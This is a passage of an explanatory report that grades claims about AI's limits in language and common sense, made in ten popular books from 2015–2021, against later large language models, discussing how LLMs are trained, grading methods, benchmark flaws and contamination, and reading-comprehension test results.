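# How claims about AI's limits in popular books of 2015–2021 fared against large language models

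## The books and the AI of their time

Between 2015 and 2021, several popular books explained artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers. Programs that learn from data had recently become good enough at recognising photographs, transcribing speech and translating web pages for millions of people to use them daily. Most of the authors had worked in the field, and most thought that companies and newspapers were exaggerating what it could do. They described what AI could not do, especially in language, reasoning and common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that humans use without noticing. Some added that the missing abilities were a long way off, or that the method then popular would never provide them.

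Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that engineers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. Most people first encountered one after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. LLMs work on the kinds of tasks that the books had described as hard for AI, so the books now serve as public forecasts by well-informed people, published at known dates.

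Many of the same authors also told readers that AI posed little danger of catastrophe. This is a risk verdict, meaning an author's view of how seriously to take the danger of AI escaping human control or causing catastrophe. A capability claim is a statement about what AI systems can do, cannot do, or will not do soon. An author can be wrong about capabilities and right about the danger, or the reverse, and it takes some work to tell which verdicts depended on which claims.

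### Which books, and why these

Ten books qualify. Each was written for general readers, was published between 2015 and 2021, and makes at least one claim about AI's abilities in language, common sense or reasoning. The claim's wording must be traceable to the author through the book itself, a published excerpt, an interview or a passage quoted by a reviewer. The report leaves out claims about biased hiring software, privacy or jobs, because better language models do not settle them either way. It also leaves out jokes. Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes a comic blog about AI, put AI at "the approximate brainpower of a worm" in the extract that Outlook Business published as *The weird world of AI*, and no experiment could confirm or refute that. The report does include her forecast in *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* that AIs would not have a humanlike understanding of the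 world "for the foreseeable future".

The list includes books regardless of how dangerous their authors thought AI was, so Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is on it. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought that losing control of AI was a serious danger. He also thought that human-level AI required several conceptual breakthroughs, including one in understanding language. If the list covered only authors who dismissed the danger, every bad forecast would count against their side, and nobody could tell whether dismissing the risk went together with poor forecasting or whether nearly everyone writing in 2019 underestimated how far AI would progress.

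Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, expected a great deal from learning machines. In *Prologue to The Master Algorithm*, he sorted his field into five schools, each with a favourite learning method that he judged "good for some things but not others". One of these methods is backpropagation, which is used to train today's LLMs. He hoped for a single algorithm that would combine the strengths of all five. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book for SIAM News in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015) and found the arguments for such an algorithm incoherent. In 2019 Davis published his own popular book with the psychologist Gary Marcus. Its fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, contains the period's most detailed claims about AI's capabilities.

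Most of the other authors were doubters too, though they doubted different things. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), thought the prospects poorer than "many people presume", as quoted by a reviewer in *AI* (2018). In Silicon Republic's *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*, she called the idea of human-level AI by 2030 nonsense and doubted that it would come this century. Hector Levesque worried about rare events. In the excerpt that Nautilus printed as *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), he described how engineers tend to handle the most common cases first and add others until the system copes with, say, 99.9 per cent of them. The excerpt's subtitle, "The long tail and the limits to training", points to the rare cases that remain. East Carolina University's catalogue entry for the book gives the examples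 of a washed-out bridge and a café with no soy milk.

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist who builds software for reporters, wanted readers to stop confusing AI in films with real AI products. A review in TLF Research's *Book Review* quotes her line "Narrow AI is what we have". Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist who researched analogy, wrote *Artificial Intelligence*, and Kassan's *Ten Years Away* quotes her verdict on machine reading. Michael Wooldridge headed the computer science department at Oxford. Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur with a background in language processing, based his argument on abduction, which is inference to the most plausible explanation of an observation. Broad (2021), in *Ghosts in the machine*, compared abduction to the guesswork of Sherlock Holmes.

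Several of the claims concern deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks and the method behind LLMs.

| Author | Book | Year | Main capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingos | *The Master Algorithm* | 2015 | No existing learning method is enough alone; a single universal one, if it exists, could derive all knowledge from data |
| Boden | *AI: Its Nature and Future* | 2016 | AI is less promising than people presume; human-level AI this century is doubtful |
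| Levesque | *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* | 2017 | Learning from masses of data will not cover unforeseen situations; that takes common sense |
| Broussard | *Artificial Unintelligence* | 2018 | General AI is a dream; AI for particular tasks is what exists |
| Marcus and Davis | *Rebooting AI* | 2019 | Computers cannot read with understanding, and deep learning will not solve the problem |
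| Mitchell | *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* | 2019 | Machines are "extremely unlikely" to reach human level in translation and reading from online data alone |
| Shane | *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* | 2019 | Humanlike understanding of the world is out of reach for the foreseeable future |
| Russell | *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Human-level AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs, including language with common sense |
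| Wooldridge | *The Road to Conscious Machines* (in the US, *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*) | 2020 | Bigger networks and more data will not give machines the knowledge that understanding a text takes; new breakthroughs must |
| Larson | *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | 2021 | Current methods cannot lead to general intelligence, because nobody knows how to program abduction |

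### What the authors could try out

Marcus and Davis collected failures of the AI products on their phones, including the voice assistants Siri, from Apple, and Alexa, from Amazon. When someone asked Siri for the nearest fast-food restaurant that was not McDonald's, it listed three restaurants, all of them McDonald's. On a car journey, Alexa correctly answered that an Audi is a vehicle but failed on whether an Audi can use petrol and whether a shark is a vehicle. WolframAlpha, a question-answering engine with large built-in tables of scientific data, could give the volume of an icosahedron "with edge length 2.3 meters", but it returned general facts about icosahedrons when the question was reworded as "whose edges are 2.3 meters long".

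Question answering in those years relied largely on matching text. Marcus and Davis explained that Google Search found pages containing the words of the query and ranked them partly by how many other pages linked to them. For a few simple questions, it looked up the answer in a table that engineers had prepared. IBM's Watson had beaten two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but almost 95 per cent of the answers on that show are titles of Wikipedia pages, so winning was often a matter of finding the right article.

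Google's Talk to Books, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil announced in early 2018, was the most ambitious of these systems. Google had turned each sentence in 100,000 books into a vector, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning near each other. The program turned each question into a vector too and returned the twenty nearest sentences, without composing any text of its own. It could not work out an answer that no sentence in the collection stated. When Marcus and Davis asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty results named Judas. When they changed "30 pieces of silver" to "30 coins", only a tenth of the results named him. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did.

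Models built for reading did somewhat better. On 16 November 2018 the two authors gave a passage from a children's novel to the leading model on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and asked four simple questions about it. The model answered two correctly.

Translation was the success, and it amazed even these critics. Google Translate had learned from very large collections of documents that exist in two languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Its mistakes still showed how little it used context. In August 2018 it translated a sentence about an electrician who "works on Sundays" with the French verb for a machine that functions. By March 2019 it chose the right verb, but the old mistake came back when the authors left off the full stop or changed the electrician to an engineer. A single failure or correction is therefore weak evidence for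 grading old claims, because it shows little more than what one version did on one day.

Microsoft's CaptionBot wrote one-line descriptions of photographs. Wooldridge, in *Why AI Can't Properly Translate Proust—Yet*, gave it a family snapshot in which the actor Matt Smith, in costume as Doctor Who, stands with his arm round an older man. The caption named Smith and described him as posing for a picture. It left out the older man, the costume, the paper cup and the time machine behind them, from which a human viewer would guess that Smith was on a tea break during filming. CaptionBot did worse on a prize-winning photograph that Mitchell discussed, of a woman in camouflage, a dog and a welcome-home balloon. Kassan reports that it failed repeatedly and returned a message that it was "under the weather".

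### How a language model works

Hardly any of these products wrote text of its own. Unlike the other authors, Shane had trained small text generators herself, and her account of one of them is still a good introduction to the subject. She gave a program a collection of knock-knock jokes and no rules. It began by producing random characters, compared them with the real jokes, and adjusted itself slightly to make its next guess closer. After one round it produced mostly the letter k and spaces. Later it learned "ock", then the fixed opening lines, and for a while it gave every joke the same punchline about a cow with no lips. Eventually it produced one joke that worked. Shane attributed this more to luck than to any grasp of puns, given how little text the program had seen.

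An LLM comes out of the same loop of guessing and correcting, on a vastly larger scale:

1. Engineers gather a huge body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.
2. The network takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one.
3. A formula scores the guess against the token that really came next. The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. A probability of 0.2 costs about 1.6, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and certainty costs nothing.
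4. Backpropagation works out, for each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters), which way a small change would lower the loss. The training program then changes all of them slightly.
5. The loop runs again over billions or trillions of tokens.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimize $L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

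The network learns about grammar, facts or the plot of a story only so far as this improves its guesses, since none of these is specified in the loop. A network that has to continue "she turned the key, but the engine would not" will do better if its parameters reflect something about cars, or at least about how people write about cars. Most of the ten authors were arguing about whether such learning could ever amount to understanding, several of them before anyone had run the loop at large scale.

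Two developments made very large models possible. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design in which each position in a text can draw directly on the other positions, and which trains efficiently on many processors at once. OpenAI then showed how much a model could improve through scaling, which means using more data, parameters and computation without a new method. Its first GPT model had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Google's BERT, from the same period, also used the transformer but learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, which suited it to answering questions about a passage but not to writing.

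A network trained only to predict the next token continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well add three more questions, as an exam paper would. Companies therefore added instruction training. People write examples of good answers, and the network trains on them. People then compare pairs of the network's answers, and engineers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the engineers adjust the first network's parameters to favour answers that the second scores highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

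Reinforcement learning on reasoning uses automatic checks instead of human judges where possible. The model works through mathematics or programming problems, writing out many intermediate steps before giving an answer. If the answer is right, training makes similar steps more likely. Developers also gave models tools through the surrounding software. When the model's output contains a request for a web search or a calculation, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An agent is a model that repeats this cycle many times while working on one task.

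The added stages make the books' claims harder to judge. Mitchell's doubt was about machines that learn "exclusively from online data". The LLMs people use today have also learned from paid human judges and machine-checked exercises, and can use search engines. Wooldridge expected progress to require "breakthroughs at least as dramatic as deep learning itself", and it is debatable whether reinforcement learning on reasoning is such a breakthrough or more deep learning.

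| Date | System | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | Next-token training on books, then adjustment to particular tasks |
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | Large gains on standard reading tests |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Whole paragraphs of fluent text from any opening |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | New tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training |
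| January 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Training on human preferences, so that the model follows instructions |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | The same approach as a free public chat service |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Much higher scores on professional exams; pictures as input |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning on long written reasoning |
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek, China) | A comparable reasoning model that anyone could download |
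| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Quick answers and long reasoning in one product |
| 2026 | Models from several companies | Agents that carry out long programming and research tasks with tools |

Nine of the ten books, all but Larson's, first appeared before GPT-3. Domingos, Boden, Levesque and Broussard published before the first GPT, and Broussard (2025), in *Investigating AI*, later described generative AI as "in its infancy in 2018". Marcus and Davis were still correcting their chapter in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Wooldridge's American edition came out in January 2021, eight months after GPT-3, but still used the 2019 version of Google Translate as its example of the state of the art. By then, the reviewer of Broussard's book for TLF Research had agreed with her that nothing close to general intelligence existed, and had named GPT-3 as the nearest thing to it.

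## How to turn a book's claim into one that can be graded

The reviewer who agreed with Broussard was right about the systems of the time, GPT-3 included, and no later model can change that. But if an author predicted that an ability was a long way off, or that neural networks would never produce it, a model released in 2023 can prove the prediction wrong. The ten books mix reports with predictions, often on the same page, so a grader first has to find the exact sentence and its hedges and decide what kind of claim it is. The grader then has to choose a test and fix the pass mark and the date, and only after that look at what LLMs have done.

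### Three sentences from one chapter

Marcus and Davis had tried the Allen Institute's model on a scene in which a boy returns a lost wallet. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, they listed five questions about the scene that any reader could answer, and wrote that "no AI yet devised could reliably handle queries like these". This is a description, meaning a claim about the systems of the author's day. Only a system that existed in 2019 could refute it, so GPT-4's answers don't count against it.

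A page earlier they had called robust machine reading "a fairly distant prospect". That is a distance claim, which puts an ability far off or out of sight, and it fails if the ability arrives soon. "Fairly" softens the forecast, while "robust" raises the standard a machine must meet for the forecast to be wrong.

Later in the chapter they wrote, "Deep learning is not going to solve this problem". This is a method claim, meaning a claim that a given technique will never produce some ability. It has no date, so a deep-learning system that solves the problem in any year refutes it. A grader has to read back a paragraph or two to find out what "this problem" was. The complaint there was that no voice assistant could integrate a series of sentences and reconstruct "both what is said and what is not", as people do whenever they read a book. A model could write good poems without solving that problem.

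Between these sentences, the authors wrote "We don't think this is impossible" about getting machines to reason flexibly about a story, and they promised to sketch some of the steps. They thought deep learning was good at learning from data but poor at building up the meaning of a sentence from its parts, and that older AI techniques had the opposite strengths. Summing up the chapter as "machines will never read" attributes to them a claim they rejected.

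Some arguments have no obvious test, and Larson's argument about abduction is nearly one of them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommended looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could contradict. They tried this on the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but cannot prove. Nothing in the argument limits what a machine can do in practice, so they drew out a weaker prediction, that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI. They also looked at Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, which still allows a program to beat every human in every situation that humans will ever meet. The testable version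 tends to be weaker than the original argument, whose author may not accept it, and the underlying philosophy may survive even if the testable version fails.

### Test, pass mark and date

Marcus and Davis wanted machines that could "reliably comprehend even basic texts". Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing systems, produce an average score, which doesn't show how consistently a system answers each question. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times, with the wording changed each time. Model A gets eight questions right every time and the other two never. Model B gets every question right eight times out of ten. Both average 80 per cent, but A is reliable on eight questions and B on none. Even a small error rate also makes it much less likely that a model will get a whole set of questions right. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering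 each of the five wallet questions correctly has only about a 59 per cent chance of getting all five right ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), if its errors are independent.

Average scores are convenient because they exist for nearly every well-known model, and researchers have often tested people on the same questions. But these authors asked for reliability, meaning consistent success across rewordings and repeated tries. Their main complaint about Talk to Books was that its answers changed with the wording. So where an author wrote "reliably" or "robust", a model passes if it succeeds as consistently as a careful human reader. Requiring perfection would be too strict, since people misread things too. Where the author set no such condition, an average at human level is enough.

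A grader also has to decide whether to test the language model alone or the whole product, with web search and the ability to run programs. For claims about what "computers" or "AI" can do, it is fair to test the whole product, because a lawyer who wants a machine to read contracts does not care which part of the software does it.

Claims about the right method for a task are harder to grade. Marcus and Davis said that the right way to find a fast-food restaurant that is not McDonald's is to list restaurants and remove the McDonald's branches, an ordinary database operation that deep-learning researchers had avoided. A current model can write and run a short program that does this. Defenders of the book could fairly call that the kind of hybrid Marcus and Davis wanted, and critics could reply that a deep-learning system wrote the program. The cleanest way to grade a method claim is to test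 the model without tools. The claim has failed if the model passes that test, and is undecided if the model passes only with tools.

The phrase "fairly distant" gives no date, so the grader must supply one. Ten years from publication seems about right to me, though a reader could defend other numbers.

 

With a five-year limit, a claim would count as correct if the ability arrived in the sixth year, although few people who read "fairly distant" in 2019 would have expected it by 2025. A twenty-year limit would give the same failures as a ten-year limit for books published since 2017, because any ability that has arrived by now arrived within ten years of publication.

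| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | A description was accurate and still fits the best systems of October 2026; a distant ability is still missing; or nothing built by the named method has passed the test |
| True when written but overtaken | A description was accurate, and later systems have the ability |
| Failed | A description was wrong about its own day; a "distant" ability arrived within ten years; or the named method produced what the author ruled out |
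| Undecided | The evidence conflicts, the available tests are faulty, or two fair readings of the sentence lead to different grades |
| Not gradable | The author named no observable test, and the sentence does not imply one |

A distance claim can fail early, but it cannot be confirmed until its ten years are up. If a claim from a 2019 book is graded "held", it has held so far but could still fail before the end of 2029.

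### Where graders go wrong

Taking the test for a claim from the book itself, before looking at any results, protects against two errors of hindsight. One is to think, now that LLMs can discuss a novel, that everyone should have seen this coming in 2019. The other is to look at what LLMs still get wrong and decide that this is what the author meant by "reading" all along.

A hostile grader can also pick the boldest sentence. Marcus and Davis wrote that computers were "still functionally illiterate", and a critic could quote only that, while an admirer could quote only "We don't think this is impossible". Armstrong and colleagues trace the habit to Schopenhauer's advice to win arguments by stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. A fair grader picks the sentence that the surrounding argument supports and keeps its hedges.

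Retesting only the old failures is a subtler mistake. The questions appear in these books because some system got them wrong, so a newer system can only match the old result or improve on it. Reruns of questions that GPT-3 got wrong have the same weakness. A fair retest adds new questions of the same kind, including some that the old systems would have answered correctly.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, can also distort scores on published questions, and so can faulty marking. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about eighteen months as a standard measure of progress. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the software tests used to grade it, and it passes only if every test succeeds. OpenAI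 put the set together in 2024, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidate problems to weed out bad ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular details of the solution, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features that the problem statement had left out. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

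OpenAI found contamination too. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not explicitly ask for, yet the parameter appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

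These faults push scores in opposite directions. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, 16 per cent of the whole set, so a programmer who did everything properly and had no inside knowledge might score only about 84 per cent. A model that remembered the fixes could do better. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had often failed, so tests that are too lax, and accept a wrong fix, would mostly be among the 362 problems it did not examine.

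OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, for lax tests as well as strict ones. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken, some because incomplete fixes can pass, and withdraws the recommendation.

The books mostly discuss reading and common sense, but the public tests of those abilities are open to the same faults, and many have been online for longer. One check is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. Mitchell notes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Another check is to read the questions, including those the model got right. A test without these faults can still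 measure the wrong thing. Marcus told Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, that making a test valid is much harder than making it reliable.

### Claims about understanding

Many of the books' strongest claims are about understanding, and a high score does not obviously refute them. Mitchell's essay explains why. She accepts that LLMs have grasped the syntax of language and appear to understand language. But a system can be right for the wrong reasons. In 2018, for example, researchers described a neural network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. LLMs also make errors that people would not, such as answering a question correctly in one wording but failing when it is reworded. Mitchell concludes that any model of the world they may have is not like ours. She adds that people, unlike a network trained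 to predict text, have bodies and motives of their own and seek out information.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that good enough prediction requires understanding. In a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes, he said that a network learning to predict text accurately is learning "a world model", including people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations". The example of the car that would not start shows why this is plausible. But a network can also predict text fairly well from shallow patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, so the argument works only if those patterns are not enough beyond some level of accuracy. Sutskever has since said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called "a very fundamental thing".

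Sutskever's claim that prediction produces some model of the world is compatible with Mitchell's claim that any such model is unlike a human one. Part of their remaining disagreement is over the word "understanding". Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Eisenstein that she was unsure whether to use the word for a system that is right 80 per cent of the time and does something bizarre the other 20. Her example at least turns the question into one about reliability, which people can measure.

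The rule is to grade a claim by the observable test its author named and to call the rest not gradable. Marcus and Davis wrote that their ideal reading machine would answer essentially any reasonable question about a text, combine information from several documents, and compose its answers instead of copying out passages. Evidence can settle whether a machine does each of these things, but it cannot settle in the same way whether the machine "genuinely" comprehends while doing them. Shane's forecast about humanlike understanding comes with no test, so on its own it gets no grade.

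This rule is hard on authors who made specific claims, because only specific claims can be proven wrong. The fairest correction is to give vague claims no credit, since a claim that no result could contradict is not evidence of foresight, even if it still seems true.

### What earlier graders did

In 1999, Kurzweil made a long list of predictions about life in 2009. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, split the list into 172 statements and had volunteers mark them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers who worked directly with him gave 42 per cent of their marks as true or weakly true. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, the figure was 30 per cent. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct.

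Part of that gap comes from how people divide up a text. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counted separately, the first prediction is a miss and the second is a hit, though a volunteer complained that the hit was trivial. Vague wording also caused trouble. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, a commenter on the call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, quoted a sentence about employees' learning and asked what Kurzweil was talking about. That round had 105 statements and 34 graders, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, and the graders marked about half of the statements plainly false.

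Using several graders reveals disagreement but does not resolve it. OpenAI had five engineers review each task in SWE-Bench Pro, and they marked 34.1 per cent of the tasks as broken, while its AI-assisted review of the same tasks marked 27.4 per cent. A large set of predictions can also be analysed wrongly. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' forecasts of AI's arrival were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and the 2014 paper repeats the finding. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed with her.

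In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded predictions from *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. They put progress on the numerical predictions at about 65 per cent of the pace they had forecast. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, but averaging individual predictions gives 75 or 84 per cent, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. They commented on the scenario's prose sentence by sentence without scoring it, conceded that one passage had been an easy prediction, and did not decide a borderline case.

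They also used SWE-bench Verified, on which they had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 per cent, and they called the progress surprisingly slow. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published this on 12 February 2026, eleven days before OpenAI released its audit. If OpenAI's engineers were right about the faulty problems, 85 per cent was slightly more than an honest solver could expect to score. The best model still fell well short of what such a solver could expect, so part of the slowness was probably real.

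Partial credit also changes the totals. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its score is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half marks for the partials. One chapter of a book can yield three claims or thirty, depending on how the grader divides it, so a percentage for each author would mostly reflect that choice. Individual grades, each next to the author's sentence and the reason for the grade, are easier to check.

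The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his predictions easier to grade than the claims in any of the books by attaching dates to them, some as late as 2050. A year after publishing them, he began reviewing them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). Adding such dates to the books now would require guessing. A grader can instead follow the method of *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known essay predicting human-level AI by 2027 and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. For Marcus and Davis's method claim, that evidence would be a model that, without tools, answers new questions about unfamiliar stories as consistently as a careful human reader.

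## Claims about reading and translation

The lost-wallet story comes from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Marcus and Davis chose it for *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* because a child can follow it even though Wilder leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street, and his father guesses that a Mr Thompson dropped it. Almanzo finds the man in a shop and asks whether he has lost a pocketbook, an old word for a wallet. Mr Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, and that it held fifteen hundred dollars. He snatches the wallet, counts the notes twice, sighs with relief and remarks that the boy didn't steal any of it.

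The five questions were why Mr Thompson slapped his pocket, whether he knew about the loss before Almanzo spoke, what Almanzo meant by "Is this it?", who almost lost $1,500, and whether all the money was still there. To explain the slap, a reader has to supply a chain of steps that Wilder left out:

1. People drop things without noticing, so Mr Thompson starts out believing that the wallet is in his pocket.
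2. Almanzo's question makes him doubt it.
3. The money matters to him, so he checks at once.
4. A hand can feel a wallet through cloth, so a slap is enough of a check.
5. He feels no wallet and concludes that it is gone.

In November 2018 the two authors gave a model four easier questions. It got the sum of money and the owner right, but it answered "counted the money" when asked what was in the pocketbook, and it named Mr Thompson as the finder. Both wrong answers are strings of words from the passage. Most reading models of the time answered by selecting a stretch of the text, and no stretch of this text explains the slap. The claim that no AI of the day could reliably handle such questions was accurate, given this common limitation as well as one model's errors.

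No one seems to have published a rerun of the five questions on a recent model. Davis keeps a public index of his own tests, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, with entries from 2016 to July 2025 on mathematics, verse, common sense and pictures of bicycles, but the wallet appears in none of the titles. A rerun would prove little, because the chapter explains the answers and any model trained on the book would have had them in its training data.

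*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) tests the same ability with new material. It hides one relevant sentence in a longer text and asks a question that shares almost no words with it. In one example, the hidden sentence places a character's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the reader has to know where the opera house is. With about 1,000 tokens of text, several times the length of the wallet scene, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly. Each question requires one unstated fact, whereas understanding the slap requires several, including facts about what a man believes. I still think the result is enough to call the 2019 description out of date for short passages.

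Marcus and Davis made a bolder claim about the same scene. They wrote that nobody could ask a deep-learning system what would have happened if Mr Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket, because the question was "not even part of the paradigm". They were thinking of networks that turn an input into a label, such as a photograph into the word "cat". They also pointed out that nobody had a collection of questions and answers as large as the bilingual documents behind Google Translate, and that any such collection would cover only a sliver of the possible questions. Both points were sound, but next-token training doesn't need such a collection, because it treats a question about an imaginary change to the story as more text to continue. The claim failed, since people now put such questions to deep-learning systems all the time, though models can answer them badly.

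### From a page to a whole book

Marcus and Davis took their other reading test from a newspaper article. On 25 April 2017 the *New York Times* noted that Ella Fitzgerald would have turned 100 that day, and that the saxophonist Loren Schoenberg, who played alongside her in 1990, compared her to "a vintage bottle of wine". Marcus and Davis asked whether she was alive in 1960, whether she was alive in 1860, whether Schoenberg ever met her, and whether he thought she was a drink. The date questions can be answered by subtracting 100 from 2017 and knowing that people are alive between birth and death. WolframAlpha had her dates of birth and death, yet answered "No" to whether she was alive in 1960, because it interpreted the question as whether she was alive now.

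Talk to Books also failed when asked who was the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980, although a person could find the answer, William Brennan, in a couple of minutes by comparing birth dates on Wikipedia. It could not list the seven Horcruxes, the hidden magical objects in the Harry Potter novels, perhaps because no sentence in its collection named all seven. As the Judas questions showed, its answers got worse with every change of wording.

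In 2025, language models still had trouble finding a sentence hidden in a text when the question was worded differently, though the texts were much longer. When Modarressi and colleagues lengthened the surrounding text to 32,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of a novel, GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent, and most of the other models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts. The models did better when the question repeated words from the hidden sentence, the same pattern Marcus and Davis had found in Talk to Books.

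The most demanding published test of reading whole books that I would rely on is *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai, Lo and colleagues, 2024). People who had recently read new novels for pleasure wrote 1,001 pairs of statements about 67 books, each pair containing one true and one false statement that differed only slightly. A model received the entire book and earned credit only if it judged both statements in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4o did best, at 55.8 per cent, and no model with publicly downloadable parameters beat guessing. Human readers got about 97 per cent of a sample right.

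Scoring by pairs gives the model a lower score than scoring by single statements would. If GPT-4o judged each statement correctly three times out of four, and its errors were independent, it would get both statements right in $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ of the pairs. Three out of four is respectable given that the model processes a novel in a minute, but it is far below the accuracy of a person who has read the book. The models also did better on statements that a single sentence of the book could settle than on those that depended on the whole plot.

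Experts working under a time limit do less well than people who have read a novel for pleasure. *LongBench v2* (Bai and colleagues, 2024) set 503 multiple-choice questions on very long materials, including sets of several documents, and allowed human experts 15 minutes for each question. The experts scored 53.7 per cent, the best model that answered directly scored 50.1 per cent, and o1-preview, which reasons at length first, scored 57.7 per cent. That comparison is probably more relevant to a busy office, but the standard here is a careful reader, and the novel-readers come closer to it.

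These models are all at least a year old, and most are older. Later models may well do better, since they take in longer texts and reason for longer before answering. The authors' forecast that robust machine reading was "a fairly distant prospect" therefore remains undecided. Models reached human level at answering questions on short texts within about five years. As of 2024 they still could not read whole books consistently, but the forecast's ten-year period runs to 2029.

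### What if the answers are in the training data?

Chatbots answer questions about Judas or the Horcruxes well, but a sceptic can rightly object that they learned these answers from the web. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer, Soni and Bamman (2023) gave GPT-4 short passages from novels with a character's name blanked out. They chose passages with no other names in them, so that a person who had not memorised the book could hardly ever guess the missing one. GPT-4 filled in many of the names correctly, and it did best on books that people often quote on the web, such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the Harry Potter novels.

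A correct answer about where Harry met Hermione, another question Talk to Books failed to answer, may therefore show only recall. The same is true of a good translation of the opening of Proust's novel, which has been available in English since 1922.

Karpinska and colleagues used recent novels so that models could not rely on memorized text, and GPT-4o still scored more than twice what guessing would give. Modarressi and colleagues wrote their hidden sentences themselves, so memory cannot explain that result either. Memory could explain why a model that seems to know *Harry Potter* by heart does so much worse with a novel published last year. A reader who tests a model only on famous examples will overrate it.

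### Newspapers, contracts and doctors' notes

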